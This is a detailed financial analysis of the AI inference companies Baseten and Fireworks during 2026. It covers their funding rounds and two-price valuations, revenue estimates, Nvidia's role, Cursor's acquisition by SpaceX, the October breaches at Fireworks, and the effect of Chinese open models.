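Cursor's security documentation listed Fireworks as the host of its own custom models, while requests for other developers' models went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Willison 2025, *Cursor*). Cursor had annualized revenue of $2 billion in April 2026, according to PitchBook (2026). If it spent a tenth of that at Fireworks, the $200 million would be a quarter of Fireworks' revenue. If it spent a twentieth, the share would be an eighth. If Fireworks lost a quarter of its volume but still had to pay for its leases, its gross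 margin would fall from 50% to 33%.

Investors in the May talks already knew that Cursor might not stay independent. On April 21, SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, announced an agreement either to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or to pay it $10 billion for joint work. PitchBook noted that the announcement left unclear whether the deal was binding. SpaceX completed the purchase in shares on August 14, according to the software vendor Hyrax.

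SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, had enough GPUs of its own to take over all the work Cursor sent to Fireworks and Baseten without much strain. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts xAI's clusters at more than 700,000 GPUs. Fireworks' total direct costs were roughly $400 million a year, half its annualized revenue in May. At $3 an hour, that amount would rent about 15,000 GPUs for a year, or about 2% of 700,000.

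ABI Research wrote that the purchase directly affected every company supplying Cursor with computing power. Cursor had already moved some work to SpaceX, training its Composer 2.5 model on the Colossus cluster. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cursor was also offering Grok 4.5, a model it had built with SpaceX's AI unit. A company can train a model on one provider's chips and serve it on another's, but an owner with spare GPUs has an obvious reason to use them for both.

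The deal could have helped the inference companies for a while. On August 28, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying Cursor, with a proposed end date of November 12, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. Cursor's users would then have to send some of their requests to other models, including Cursor's own, which the inference companies could run.

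Cursor was still a Fireworks customer almost three months after SpaceX took over, when a Fireworks spokesperson named it among the customers the company was helping after a security breach, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The breach ended, or at least interrupted, the relationship. An attacker had obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, used it to find more credentials, and on October 29 placed a malicious program in Cursor's extension marketplace. By November 20 Cursor had moved all its inference traffic off Fireworks and deactivated the key, according to *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026).

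The move is the hardest test so far of the claim that customers with tuned models stay with their supplier. Cursor had run its own models on Fireworks since at least May 2025, and it moved everything elsewhere within about three weeks of the attack, unless it had started moving earlier. Few customers could leave that quickly. Cursor already used several inference companies, and its owner had its own GPUs. A medical software company with one supplier and no GPUs would need much longer.

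Baseten also supplies Cursor and may have picked up some of the traffic after the departure, though Rojas does not say where it went. But SpaceX can bring Baseten's work for Cursor in-house too. Baseten's exposure to Cursor is no better known than Fireworks' was.

### Nvidia as supplier, shareholder and rival

Nvidia put $150 million into Baseten's January funding round, half of the total. It has also been an investor in Fireworks since 2024 and invested again in July, according to Fireworks (2026). Both companies spend much of their money renting Nvidia's chips.

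This arrangement raises the suspicion of circular financing. Nvidia buys shares in an inference company, which uses the cash to rent chips from a cloud provider, which then buys more chips from Nvidia. Some of the money Nvidia invested comes back to it as sales, making demand for its chips look stronger than it is. If Nvidia stopped investing, part of that demand would disappear.

Baseten's gross margin is the best answer to this worry. At a 50% margin, its $600 million of annualized revenue in March implies about $300 million a year in GPU costs. Nvidia's $150 million would have covered six months of those costs, but customers were already paying Baseten twice what the GPUs cost. The circular funding would be a serious problem if the margin were negative, because investors would be paying part of the rent for chips that customers were not willing to pay for in full.

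Investors do pay for some of the chips, though. Prepayments of 20% to 30% are due before the new GPUs bring in any revenue, so new equity, including Nvidia's, finances the expansion. Many of the customers are also startups funded partly by venture capital. If their investors lose interest, these startups will buy fewer tokens, however healthy Baseten's margin was in March.

Nvidia also competes with the companies it backs. It bought Lepton, an inference startup, and opened a marketplace for GPU cloud capacity. It probably supports independent inference companies because Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Nvidia is safer if customers can also get inference from companies that have no chip to promote. But Nvidia gains whichever inference company wins, so its investment reflects confidence in the inference market more than in Baseten or Fireworks.

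OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that compete with the open ones, and the two labs were also "gobbling up more chip capacity", in Renbarger and Weber's words. A cloud provider with GPUs to lease for five years will often prefer the largest customer. Srivastava told the podcast's hosts that capacity kept him up at night, and Baseten held a company meeting at 4 p.m. every day to work out how to serve its customers with the GPUs it had.

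The shortage brought customers to companies that had secured GPUs, but it also pushed those companies to commit to more GPUs. With a wait of 12 to 15 months, chips ordered in June 2026 would arrive between June and September 2027. The buyer would then need customers for them at whatever price tokens sold for.

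## June and July 2026: both rounds close above the reported prices

### What each company signed

On June 22, 2026, Baseten announced a $1.5 billion Series F at a valuation of $13 billion. Four days earlier, *Baseten raises $1.5bn at up to $13bn for AI inference* (Dina, 2026) had relayed a Wall Street Journal report that some investors were buying shares at a valuation of $11 billion, the figure from the May talks, and others at $13 billion. The higher valuation was still below the roughly $15 billion that some investors had reportedly offered in May.

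On July 16, Fireworks announced a $1.505 billion Series D at a valuation of $17.5 billion (Fireworks, 2026), about 17% above the $15 billion Bloomberg reported in May. If the $15 billion excluded the new investment and the $17.5 billion includes it, the comparable earlier figure is about $16.5 billion, and the increase is about 6%.

| Company | Reported in May | Signed | Lead investors | Revenue multiple |
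|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseten | $1 billion at $11 billion | $1.5 billion, part at $11 billion and part at $13 billion | Altimeter, Conviction, Spark, with Sands and Wellington as co-leads | 18 to 22, on March revenue |
| Fireworks | Unknown amount at $15 billion | $1.505 billion at $17.5 billion | Atreides, Index, TCV | At most 17.5, on July revenue |

Fireworks' multiple fell from about 19 in May because annualized revenue grew faster than the price, from $800 million to more than $1 billion. The company expected to reach $2 billion before the end of the year, according to 20VC's *Lin Qiao* (2026), the notes to a podcast interview with Fireworks' chief executive. (20VC's venture fund had just joined the round.) To reach that, revenue would have to grow about 13% a month, roughly its pace between May and July.

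Each company raised far more that summer than in all its earlier rounds combined, which had brought in about $585 million for Baseten and $327 million for Fireworks. Much of the new money came from a different kind of investor. Altimeter, Sands, Wellington and Atreides all buy listed shares as well as private ones, and the Fireworks round also included Lone Pine, a hedge fund, and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Firms like these can write larger checks than most venture funds, and they often invest in private companies they expect to go public within a few years. Their arrival fits Srivastava's remark in May that strict lease terms push a company to list its shares sooner, though neither company announced a listing.

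Existing shareholders put in more money too. Blackbird called its share of the Baseten round its largest investment ever. Baseten's *Announcing our Series F* does not list Nvidia or CapitalG, which both invested in January. Nvidia did invest again in Fireworks, so the worry about circular financing applies more to the July round than to the June one.

### Two prices for one company

In an ordinary round, every new investor pays the same price per share. In a two-price round, the lead investor usually buys first at a lower price, and the others buy at a higher price days or weeks later. The company then announces the whole sum at the higher valuation. *The Art of the Two-Step*, by a partner at the law firm Foley & Lardner, gives the example of a lead investor who buys at a $200 million valuation and others who join at $500 million three to eight weeks later. In March, Starcloud, which plans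 data centers in space, announced a $170 million round and put its own value at $1.1 billion. According to Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream*, the venture firm Benchmark had bought the first portion at a $250 million valuation, days before the other investors bought the rest.

A high valuation helps a startup recruit engineers and reassures customers. Existing owners also give up a smaller share of the company for each dollar raised at $13 billion than at $11 billion. A lead investor that buys at a discount gets more shares for its money and an immediate paper gain. Anyone who bought into Baseten at $11 billion had a paper gain of 18% when the company announced a $13 billion valuation. Founders agree to the discount because a well-known lead attracts other investors, which matters most for a company with little revenue.

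Investors' reasons for accepting the higher price are less obvious. Huxiu's *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026), a Chinese version of a Forbes article, describes funds that missed OpenAI and Anthropic and would rather overpay than miss the next one. Large technology companies care less about the price because their investments often come with chip supplies or cloud contracts. Some buyers also hope to resell their shares to other investors while the excitement lasts.

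Baseten has not said how the $1.5 billion was divided between the two prices, or who paid which. Suppose half the money came in at each price and the company has 1 billion shares, counted the same way in both cases, so that a share costs $11 or $13. At $11, $750 million buys 68.2 million shares, and at $13 it buys 57.7 million. Together the investors get 125.9 million shares at an average of $11.92 each, for an effective valuation of about $11.9 billion. The result is slightly below the midpoint of $12 billion because the cheaper half of the money buys more shares. Other splits give different results:

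| Share of the money invested at $11 billion | Effective valuation | How far $13 billion exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $12.4 billion | 5% |
| 50% | $11.9 billion | 9% |
| 75% | $11.4 billion | 14% |
| 90% | $11.2 billion | 16% |

Whatever the split, the headline overstates the average price by less than 18%. That gap is small compared with other rounds. Ineffable Intelligence, an AI research startup with no product, raised $11 million at a valuation of about $55 million before the investment, then $1.1 billion at $4 billion about a month later, according to Huxiu. Even in that case, one person familiar with the deal said that Sequoia, which invested at both prices, put in most of its money at the higher one.

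Foley & Lardner argues that a higher second price is defensible if something important happened between the two deals, such as a large new contract. Baseten's revenue had tripled in the first quarter, so a firm that agreed on $11 billion in May and one that joined in June could have seen quite different sales figures. That may explain the higher price, but this is a guess, and the two groups may instead have had unequal bargaining power.

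Employees who join after such a round can gain less if the company does well because, Huxiu reports, the price at which their options let them buy shares tends to follow the announced valuation more closely than the blended one. Baseten was on course to triple its headcount, according to Blackbird, so most of its staff would soon be people hired after the announcement. The gap between the two valuations is at most 18%, so the effect on them is modest.

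### How common such rounds became

According to Foley & Lardner, data from Carta, which makes software for tracking share ownership, shows 20 of these deals over six to twelve months, with the pace picking up at the end of 2025. By mid-2026, Weston Moyer of MVP Ventures estimated that about a quarter of the deals he had seen in recent months had two prices, and six other early-stage investors gave Newcomer similar accounts. The two measures differ because Moyer sees the deals that reach one venture firm, while Carta has to identify a structure that companies have little reason to advertise.

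Brendan Foody, the chief executive of the AI training company Mercor, called the practice "deceptive" and accused Sequoia of using it repeatedly. Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, replied that it was rare and that the later investors had chosen to pay more. Both can be right about a given deal, because the later investors may know what the first ones paid while a job applicant or customer knows only the headline valuation.

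On October 22, Bloomberg reported that venture firms were using the structure to push up AI startups' valuations, according to *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round* (Dina, 2026). By then, some companies had used more than two prices. Gimlet Labs, another inference startup, raised $300 million in three tranches at a top valuation of about $3 billion, 16 times its previous one, according to The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy*. Baseten used two prices again in its next round.

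### More volume, less revenue per unit

Baseten said in its June announcement that its revenue had grown 20-fold in a year and its inference volume 40-fold, so revenue per unit of volume had halved. The company's figures for 2025 implied a fall of about 90%. The decline therefore seems to have slowed, although the two periods overlap and Baseten has not said what it counts as volume.

The company did not disclose its revenue in dollars. If the 20-fold growth refers to the year to March, as in the May reports, annualized revenue was still $600 million. If it refers to the year to June, annualized revenue was probably about $1.1 billion, based on an interpolated $56 million for June 2025. An effective valuation of $11.9 billion is 20 times the first figure and about 11 times the second. The choice of period changes the multiple far more than the choice between the two prices does.

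Falling revenue per unit helps demand but puts pressure on margins. After the winter's 38% rise in H100 rents, a company that earns half as much per unit has to process about 2.8 times as many units per GPU hour to keep the same gross margin. Better software, newer chips and a shift toward smaller models can all contribute to that increase.

Fireworks publishes token counts, which allow a direct estimate of its revenue per token. The table uses both of the company's conflicting counts for October 2025, the lower one it gave at the time and the higher one in its July 2026 announcement.

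| Date | Tokens per day | Annualized revenue | Revenue per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, as stated in July 2026 | 15 trillion | $280 million | 5.1 cents |
| October 2025, as stated at the time | 10 trillion | $280 million | 7.7 cents |
| May 2026 | About 30 trillion | $800 million | 7.3 cents |
| July 2026 | 40 trillion | $1 billion | 6.8 cents |

The October figure of 10 trillion tokens is almost certainly correct. Telecom Live's *As AI industry booms, Lin Qiao, CEO of $4 billion startup*, which relays Business Insider, gives 10 trillion for late 2025, 13 trillion for early 2026 and 15 trillion only later. Activant Capital's *Inference Platforms* (2026) also gives 13 trillion for the first quarter. Fireworks' revenue per token therefore fell by about 11% after October. The higher October figure in the July announcement made the growth in tokens look like a near tripling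 when they had quadrupled.

The token counts also make a sudden jump in the spring look more likely than seven months of steady growth at Fireworks. The May figure in the table comes from Komo's *How much has Fireworks AI raised?*, which draws on Bloomberg's report. Steady growth from 10 trillion tokens a day in October to 30 trillion in late May would have brought the company to about 19 trillion by the end of February, well above the 13 trillion published for that quarter. At October's revenue per token, 13 trillion a day is worth about $360 million a year, much closer to the February estimate of $315 million than to the $510 million that steady revenue growth would imply. A sudden jump is also more likely to have come from a few very large customers.

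### Why the average token price misleads

Caching is one reason the average is so far below Fireworks' list prices. In the earlier example of the 20-step bug fix, it lowers the cost from $1.46 to $0.42 per million tokens. Revenue per token falls by about 70% for the same work, with no change in list prices. As agents account for more of the traffic, a larger share of tokens is cached input, and the average drops further.

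Dedicated GPUs also distort the figure. A customer who pays $8.00 an hour for an H100 and runs 50 million tokens through it in that hour pays 16 cents per million. If traffic doubles and the GPU can keep up, the average falls to 8 cents, but Fireworks earns the same amount. Training jobs raise the average because they bring in revenue without adding to the tokens served. Smaller models and volume discounts lower it. Nobody outside the company knows how large each of these effects is, so the average could fall 11% with or without a steep price war.

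Fireworks' revenue grew about 3.6-fold between October and July while its token volume grew fourfold, so additional use accounts for all of the increase. These figures rule out the possibility that the companies grew by raising prices during a GPU shortage. Together, the two increases are also stronger evidence of demand than token growth alone. An inefficient agent can use several times as many tokens to do the same job, but customers would have had little reason to pay 3.6 times as much in total for wasted steps.

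### How much of the traffic is customized

Investors expected customers with their own tuned models to stay with their supplier, so the share of traffic from such models matters. Fireworks wrote in *Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR* that more than 95% of its tokens came from models specialized on customers' own data. The company also gave a figure of 95% in its press release.

Two Fireworks investors published a much lower number on the same day. Index Ventures' *Candid with Index* (2026) put the share at about two-thirds. Yem's *Fireworks Lights the Fuse on Open Models*, written for Operator Collective, a smaller investor in the round, put it at 65%. Yem's sentence is identical to the one in the press release except for the number. Both probably come from a Fireworks text, and the company either corrected the figure late or widened its definition. A wider definition could include models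 that Fireworks had tuned for speed without training them on a customer's data, although the company's own post rules that out.

If 5% of 40 trillion daily tokens come from unmodified models, customers could move only about 2 trillion of them to another provider just by redirecting their software. If the share is 35%, they could move 14 trillion. Customized models account for most of the traffic under either figure, so that is the safer claim to rely on. Their share of revenue could differ from their share of tokens, because small tuned models can produce huge numbers of cheap tokens.

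### The move into post-training

Both companies were putting more effort into training customers' models as well as running them, partly because it was getting harder to tell the companies apart by serving alone. Sacra had credited Fireworks' margins to its proprietary engine, but according to Yem, Fireworks now tests each workload on the leading open serving frameworks, picks the fastest and improves it with its own code. Baseten's approach is similar. Yem had an incentive to praise Fireworks' technology, but said that none of its main techniques was exclusive to the company and that the hard part was tuning them all together.

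Baseten had fully absorbed the team from Parsed, the post-training startup it bought in December. Blackbird reports that this team builds fine-tuned models for new customers, most recently for Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. Customers with their own specialists can use Loops, Baseten's self-service product for reinforcement learning. The platform also saves copies of a model during training so that customers don't have to start again after a hardware failure, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI inference provider Baseten reportedly raising $1.5B in funding* (2026). After the September 2025 round, Srivastava had told PYMNTS that the aim was to own the "entire loop" of training, evaluation, fine-tuning and inference.

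Fireworks offered an AI agent to do some of the specialist's work. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI infrastructure startup Fireworks closes $1.5B round at $17.5B valuation* (2026), a developer describes the task and uploads examples, and the agent chooses the training settings and adds more training data if needed. This addresses the shortage of in-house skills that Srivastava had named as the main obstacle for large companies. To reach those companies, Fireworks had also hired George Hu, a former Salesforce and Twilio executive, as president.

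Blackbird argues that post-training makes inference revenue compound. Each request to a model produces data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts more requests. This works only if the data shows whether the answers were good and the customer's users consent to training on what they type. A coding assistant gets this feedback when users accept or reject its edits, but a contract summarizer may get none for months, until someone notices a missing clause.

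Competition from the AI labs gave application makers another reason to train their own models. OpenAI had released a coding agent, so a company that sold a coding tool and paid OpenAI for tokens was helping to fund a rival. Even so, Blackbird estimated that custom and open models accounted for only 5% of model spending across the whole market, against 30% to 50% at the most advanced application companies. Blackbird sees this gap as room to grow. It could also mean post-training mainly benefits companies with unusual amounts of data and skilled engineers.

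Customers that train models on Fireworks do not always stay. Cursor, its best-known training customer, trained Composer 2 there, and Yem reports that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a widely used coding test. Cursor still went to SpaceX to train the next version, and later moved its inference away from Fireworks too.

### What the money was for

Baseten planned to spend its $1.5 billion on computing power, software and staff. Fireworks said its money would go toward engineers, computing capacity and closer partnerships with Microsoft and Nvidia. Neither company published a breakdown, but salaries alone could not use up such sums soon. A company of 200 people would spend $200 million a year on staff even if each person cost an average of $1 million.

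The companies could quickly spend the rest on computing capacity. In October, Fireworks planned to expand its capacity three- to fourfold within a year, and by July its traffic had already quadrupled. If Baseten used half of its new money for the deposits that cloud providers demanded, at 25% of each contract, it would sign $3 billion of leases. Over five years, the rent would be $600 million a year, as much as Baseten's annualized revenue in March.

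## August to December 2026: valuations double again while AI shares fall

### The autumn rounds

By September, reports put Baseten's next valuation near $26 billion, according to Nexithon Technologies. That was twice the higher of the two prices in its June round. Modal, whose valuation rose even faster, was closing a $750 million round in October at $15.75 billion, 3.4 times its valuation in May.

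On October 21, Business Insider reported that Fireworks was discussing a round at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion, 71% to 129% above its July valuation. The talks were early, the valuation could still change, and Fireworks declined to comment, according to 智东西's *黄仁勋投的复旦女学霸，又要融资了！估值冲刺2688亿* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. On November 10, Bloomberg's sources gave the same range and said the talks were still under way, in the article that Claims Journal carried. Fal, which serves image, video and sound models, had reached a $16 billion valuation on November 3.

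Baseten's round came last. Bloomberg reported on October 30 that the company was about to raise some $2 billion, part at a valuation of $26 billion and part at $30 billion. *Baseten Raises $3 Billion at $30 Billion Valuation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 the company announced a $3 billion Series G at those two valuations, led by Sands Capital and Altimeter. Webrazzi's *Baseten, 30 milyar dolar değerleme üzerinden 3 milyar dolar yatırım aldı* (2026) gives the same terms. The amount seems to have grown by half in five weeks, although Faisal gives Bloomberg's October figure as $2 billion to $3 billion.

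As in June, Baseten has not said how much it raised at each price. If it raised half at each, the effective valuation is about $27.9 billion. Whatever the split, the $30 billion headline valuation is at most 15% above the effective valuation, slightly less than the maximum for June.

Both lead investors already owned Baseten shares from the June round, which Altimeter led and Sands co-led. The higher price also raised the paper value of those shares, so it is weaker evidence of Baseten's worth than an outsider's bid would be. Some of the other money came from firms that were not on Baseten's investor lists for January or June, including General Atlantic and Sound Ventures. Nvidia and CapitalG, which were not on the June list, returned.

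### What Baseten's tripled revenue amounts to

Baseten said its annual recurring revenue had tripled since its last fundraise but gave no dollar amount. The latest public dollar estimate is still Sacra's $600 million for March. If revenue has tripled from there, it is now $1.8 billion a year, and a $30 billion valuation is about 17 times that.

This estimate assumes a base of $600 million, which makes sense only if Baseten counts from the figures its June investors saw while they were deciding. Baseten's revenue had just tripled in a single quarter, so it is unlikely to have stayed flat from March to June. If Baseten counts from actual sales in June, the base may have been about $1.1 billion, the figure implied by 20-fold growth in the year to June. Annualized revenue would then be about $3.4 billion and the multiple about 9.

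In May, Baseten investor Sarah Guo said the company expected more than $1 billion of revenue in 2026, which fits the lower figure better. Steady growth from $600 million in March to $1.8 billion in November would bring in about $1.06 billion over the calendar year. Growth to the higher figure would bring in about $1.6 billion, and a company expecting that much would probably have given a bigger number than $1 billion.

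Whichever base is used, investors paid about 23% less for each dollar of revenue in December than in June, because the headline valuation rose 2.3-fold while revenue tripled. Baseten's multiple had also fallen between January and May because its revenue grew faster than its valuation.

### Net dollar retention

Baseten also reported net dollar retention above 400%, according to TrustList's *Baseten raises $3bn Series G at $30bn to run companies' own models*. This means the customers it had a year earlier now spend more than four times as much in total. Any figure above 100% means a company's revenue would grow even without new customers.

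Retention can be high even when customers have left or one account provides most of the revenue. Suppose three customers each spent $1 million a year ago. One has since left, one still spends $1 million and one now spends $11 million. Retention is 400%, although a third of the customers are gone and nearly all the revenue comes from a single account. Baseten said in May that none of its 30 largest customers had ever left, which makes customer losses less likely, but it has published nothing that would rule out dependence on a single account.

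Even so, the figure is more convincing in December than it was in the spring, because it now covers more revenue. If revenue grew steadily between Sacra's estimates for March and December 2025, Baseten had about $160 million of annualized revenue in November 2025. At four times that amount, customers who have been with Baseten for more than a year would now account for roughly $650 million, a little over a third of the lower revenue estimate of $1.8 billion. The same method puts their share at only a fifth in March. On the higher estimate of $3.4 billion, however, their share is still about a fifth.

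Baseten can't sustain this level of retention for long. Repeating it would require current customers to increase their spending from $1.8 billion a year to $7.2 billion by the end of 2027.

TrustList names Canva, Coinbase, Datadog and HubSpot among Baseten's customers. All four are much older than ChatGPT, so Baseten is no longer selling only to startups that built their whole product around AI. But they are technology companies with many engineers, so their choice is weak evidence of whether a bank or an insurer would choose Baseten over Amazon.

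### The price of Fireworks

The last public figure for Fireworks' annualized revenue, more than $1 billion, dates from July. Nexithon Technologies calculates that a $40 billion valuation is about 40 times that amount, compared with 17.5 times in the July round, and calls the difference a bet on undisclosed growth.

The comparison probably makes the new price look worse than it is, because it uses an October valuation but July sales. Fireworks told 20VC in the summer that it expected annualized revenue of $2 billion by the end of the year. If it was on course for that, its annualized revenue was already about $1.5 billion when the talks became public.

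| Valuation | Annualized revenue | Where the revenue figure comes from | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseten, $30 billion | $1.8 billion | Three times Sacra's March estimate | About 17 |
| Baseten, $30 billion | $3.4 billion | Three times the June figure implied by 20-fold growth | About 9 |
| Fireworks, $30 billion to $40 billion | $1 billion | Company statement, July | 30 to 40 |
| Fireworks, $30 billion to $40 billion | $1.5 billion | Growth of 13% a month until late October | 20 to 27 |
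| Fireworks, $30 billion to $40 billion | $2 billion | Company forecast for the end of 2026 | 15 to 20 |

A valuation of $35 billion, the middle of the range, is 17.5 times revenue of $2 billion, the same multiple as in July. The investors in the talks may therefore have been valuing Fireworks as if it had already met the forecast. They would be paying in advance for about two months of growth, while the company was giving several large customers a reason to leave.

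### The break-ins at Fireworks

On October 6, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials to read passwords and access keys that a small number of customers had stored for evaluation jobs. In its first notice, on October 9, Fireworks said that the attacker had not reached models or data. On October 23, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day they used that access to get into the machines and run their own program (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

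Fireworks AI issued a fuller notice on November 9. It said the attackers had reached account and billing records, including invoices and balances. For a few customers, they had also reached secrets, parts of datasets and the weights of unfinished models. The company does not store card numbers. It said it had no evidence that prompts, outputs or other inference traffic had leaked, and that it had seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after October 25. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the second breach involved tens of thousands of files.

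Notion, a Fireworks customer, reports in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) that the stolen data included transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant, that fewer than 1% of its workspaces were affected, and that most of the transcripts could not be traced to a person or company. According to David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026), the attacker also used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence details in a cloud environment that Uber, another customer, had built for Fireworks, and Uber's alerts never went off. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* counts at least 7,870 people affected in three US states.

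Fireworks AI promises on its *data security* page not to store prompts or outputs from open models unless the user opts in. That promise and the account of Notion's transcripts can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Notion also used Fireworks to sort past conversations by topic and purpose, so that its customers could see how they used AI. The transcripts for such a job are more like a stored dataset than live traffic, and the promise apparently did not protect them.

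This matters for post-training, which both companies hope will keep their customers from leaving. A server can answer a question without storing it, but post-training requires the customer to hand over examples, often taken from its own users, and to leave a half-finished model on the provider's machines for days or weeks. The customers who are hardest for a rival to win therefore also have the most to lose from a break-in.

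The provider also holds keys to its customers' systems, which is how the theft at Fireworks led to a malicious program in Cursor's extension marketplace.

Fireworks attributed the first attack to a criminal group that steals access to AI models and resells it, a practice known as LLMjacking. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, has seen such thefts run up more than $100,000 of charges in one day. An inference company is an obvious target because it provides access to many expensive models and has the GPUs to run them.

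Notion learned of the theft on the evening of November 2 and disconnected its systems from Fireworks within about 12 hours. It now serves its open-weight models without Fireworks. Uber has also cut its data connections, and Cursor had moved all its inference off Fireworks by November 20. Notion's departure weakens the argument that a product's dependence on its inference provider makes leaving too risky, because the theft made staying look riskier. But Notion already used Baseten as well, so its departure doesn't prove that every customer could leave as quickly.

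None of the three has said how much it spent at Fireworks, and the lost revenue may be small for a company with more than 10,000 customers. Bloomberg's sources still gave the $30 billion to $40 billion range the day after the fuller notice, though that was probably too early for investors to have changed their offers. Also on November 9, Fireworks announced a new chief financial officer, Dave Wehner, who had held the same post at Meta (Dina, 2026, *Dave Wehner leaves Meta to become CFO of AI start-up Fireworks*). His experience running the finances of a very large listed company would be useful in a public offering.

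### Falling shares and rising private prices

Shares of listed AI companies fell while these companies were negotiating. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, reported that investors were worried about how AI companies would finance their spending and whether it would pay off. They also feared that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. The PHLX index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*.

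Bloomberg reported Baseten's two prices six days before the worst of the fall in AI shares, and the company announced the same figures four weeks after it. On the same day as Baseten's announcement, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, also announced more than $3 billion in funding at a $78 billion valuation.

This is partly because Baseten's price changes only when it sells new shares, two or three times a year, so sceptics can't push it down in between. Investors who have agreed on terms could also lose their place in a round that others want to join if they try to renegotiate after a bad week on the stock market. Their preferred shares usually protect them better in a slump than ordinary shares would.

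Growth can also hide a fall in what investors will pay per dollar of revenue. If they pay a quarter less, as they now do for chip makers' shares, a company needs a third more revenue to keep the same valuation. Baseten's revenue grew about 15% a month if it went from $600 million in March to $1.8 billion in November, and at that rate a company would need about two months to add a third. At 3% a month it would need almost ten, and would probably have to accept a lower price in its next round.

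When private valuations are compared with revenue, the two markets diverged less than the headlines suggest. Baseten's revenue multiple fell by about 23% between June and December, so private investors were not paying more for each dollar of its sales. The chip index fell by a similar amount, but this is partly a coincidence, since the periods differ and Baseten's terms were already known before November 5.

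Listed chip makers and inference companies also have partly different interests. If chip shares fall because investors expect a glut, GPU rents should fall too, and Baseten's margins would improve. But Reuters describes worries that cloud providers won't be able to borrow cheaply or get permission to build, in which case they will add fewer GPUs and rents will stay high.

Nexithon Technologies argues that public and private valuations cannot diverge forever, because listed companies that rent out GPUs and private inference companies both depend on GPUs earning more than they cost. Public investors currently judge the GPU rental companies by their borrowing terms, while private investors judge the inference companies by their growth. The argument is persuasive for the part of Baseten's revenue that is close to plain GPU rental, but it applies less to revenue from software and training, which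 can earn a margin even when GPUs are plentiful.

Srivastava says Baseten is working toward listing its shares. If it does, the private investors who bought in at valuations of up to $30 billion will find out what multiple public investors accept.

### Models from China

The demand that supports these prices depends on a supply of good open-weight models, and the best of them come from China. In August, a banner on Baseten's website promoted DeepSeek V4 Pro as "Frontier intelligence at a fraction of the cost", and in September the company advertised a live briefing on GLM 5.3. Both models are Chinese, as are several of the main models on Fireworks' price list. Baseten and Fireworks pay nothing to develop these models, but they do not control when the next one arrives or whether its developer publishes the weights.

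Chinese developers have trained some models in data centers outside China, where they could use Nvidia chips without importing them. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

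The rule cannot affect models that are already public. Anyone who has downloaded GLM 5.3 can keep running it, so the rule does not threaten current revenue. But it could cause open models to fall further behind closed ones. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, and each one starts out six months behind the best closed model. Just before the next release, customers are using a model that is a year behind. If releases come once a year, that lag grows to 18 months, even if each new model still starts out only six months behind. With fewer chips to train on, new models would probably start out further behind than that.

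Customers with simple tasks would hardly care, but a company that sells a coding agent might move its work back to Claude or GPT. On the other hand, a slower pace would let customers benefit from each tuned model for longer before they had to tune a newer one.

Some open models come from outside China. Faisal credits improving open models from Nvidia and the French company Mistral with driving Baseten's growth, and Fireworks sells access to OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B. Nvidia has reason to keep publishing models because they increase demand for its chips. The rule could even help inference companies by easing the GPU shortage a little, since overseas data centers that lose Chinese tenants will need others.

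### Routing, sandboxes and training tools

Baseten's newer products would reduce some of these risks. 中财网's *AI推理基础设施火爆 Baseten半年估值涨至300亿* (2026) lists an AI gateway, guardrails (filters that check a model's inputs and outputs) and sandboxes for agents, along with Loops, the company's training product.

A gateway is a single entry point through which a customer's software can reach many models, including closed ones. It also allows routing, or sending each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. In the spring, one coding job cost about $3.00 on Claude Opus 4.7 and $0.60 on Kimi K2.6. A customer that sent 80% of its jobs to Kimi and kept the hardest 20% on Claude would pay an average of $1.08 per job, 64% less than using Claude for every job. The gateway also makes Baseten less dependent on open models keeping up with closed ones. If open models fall behind, customers can send more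 requests to closed models without leaving Baseten, though Baseten presumably earns less on requests that run on another company's servers.

In late October, Baseten also released its own model, joey-1. Dina describes it as an "open decision model" priced at one cent per million tokens, 1/140 of what Fireworks charges for GLM 5.3 input. At that price, a trillion tokens would bring in only $10,000, so joey-1 is more likely to attract customers than to earn much itself.

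Sandboxes reduce dependence on GPUs because they run mostly on ordinary processors, which are cheaper and easier to get. Baseten now sells them, as Modal does, and has bought Blaxel, a startup that builds infrastructure for agents. An agent may run code after every call to a model, so a company that sells both inference and sandboxes earns money from both, and the customer has one fewer supplier to connect.

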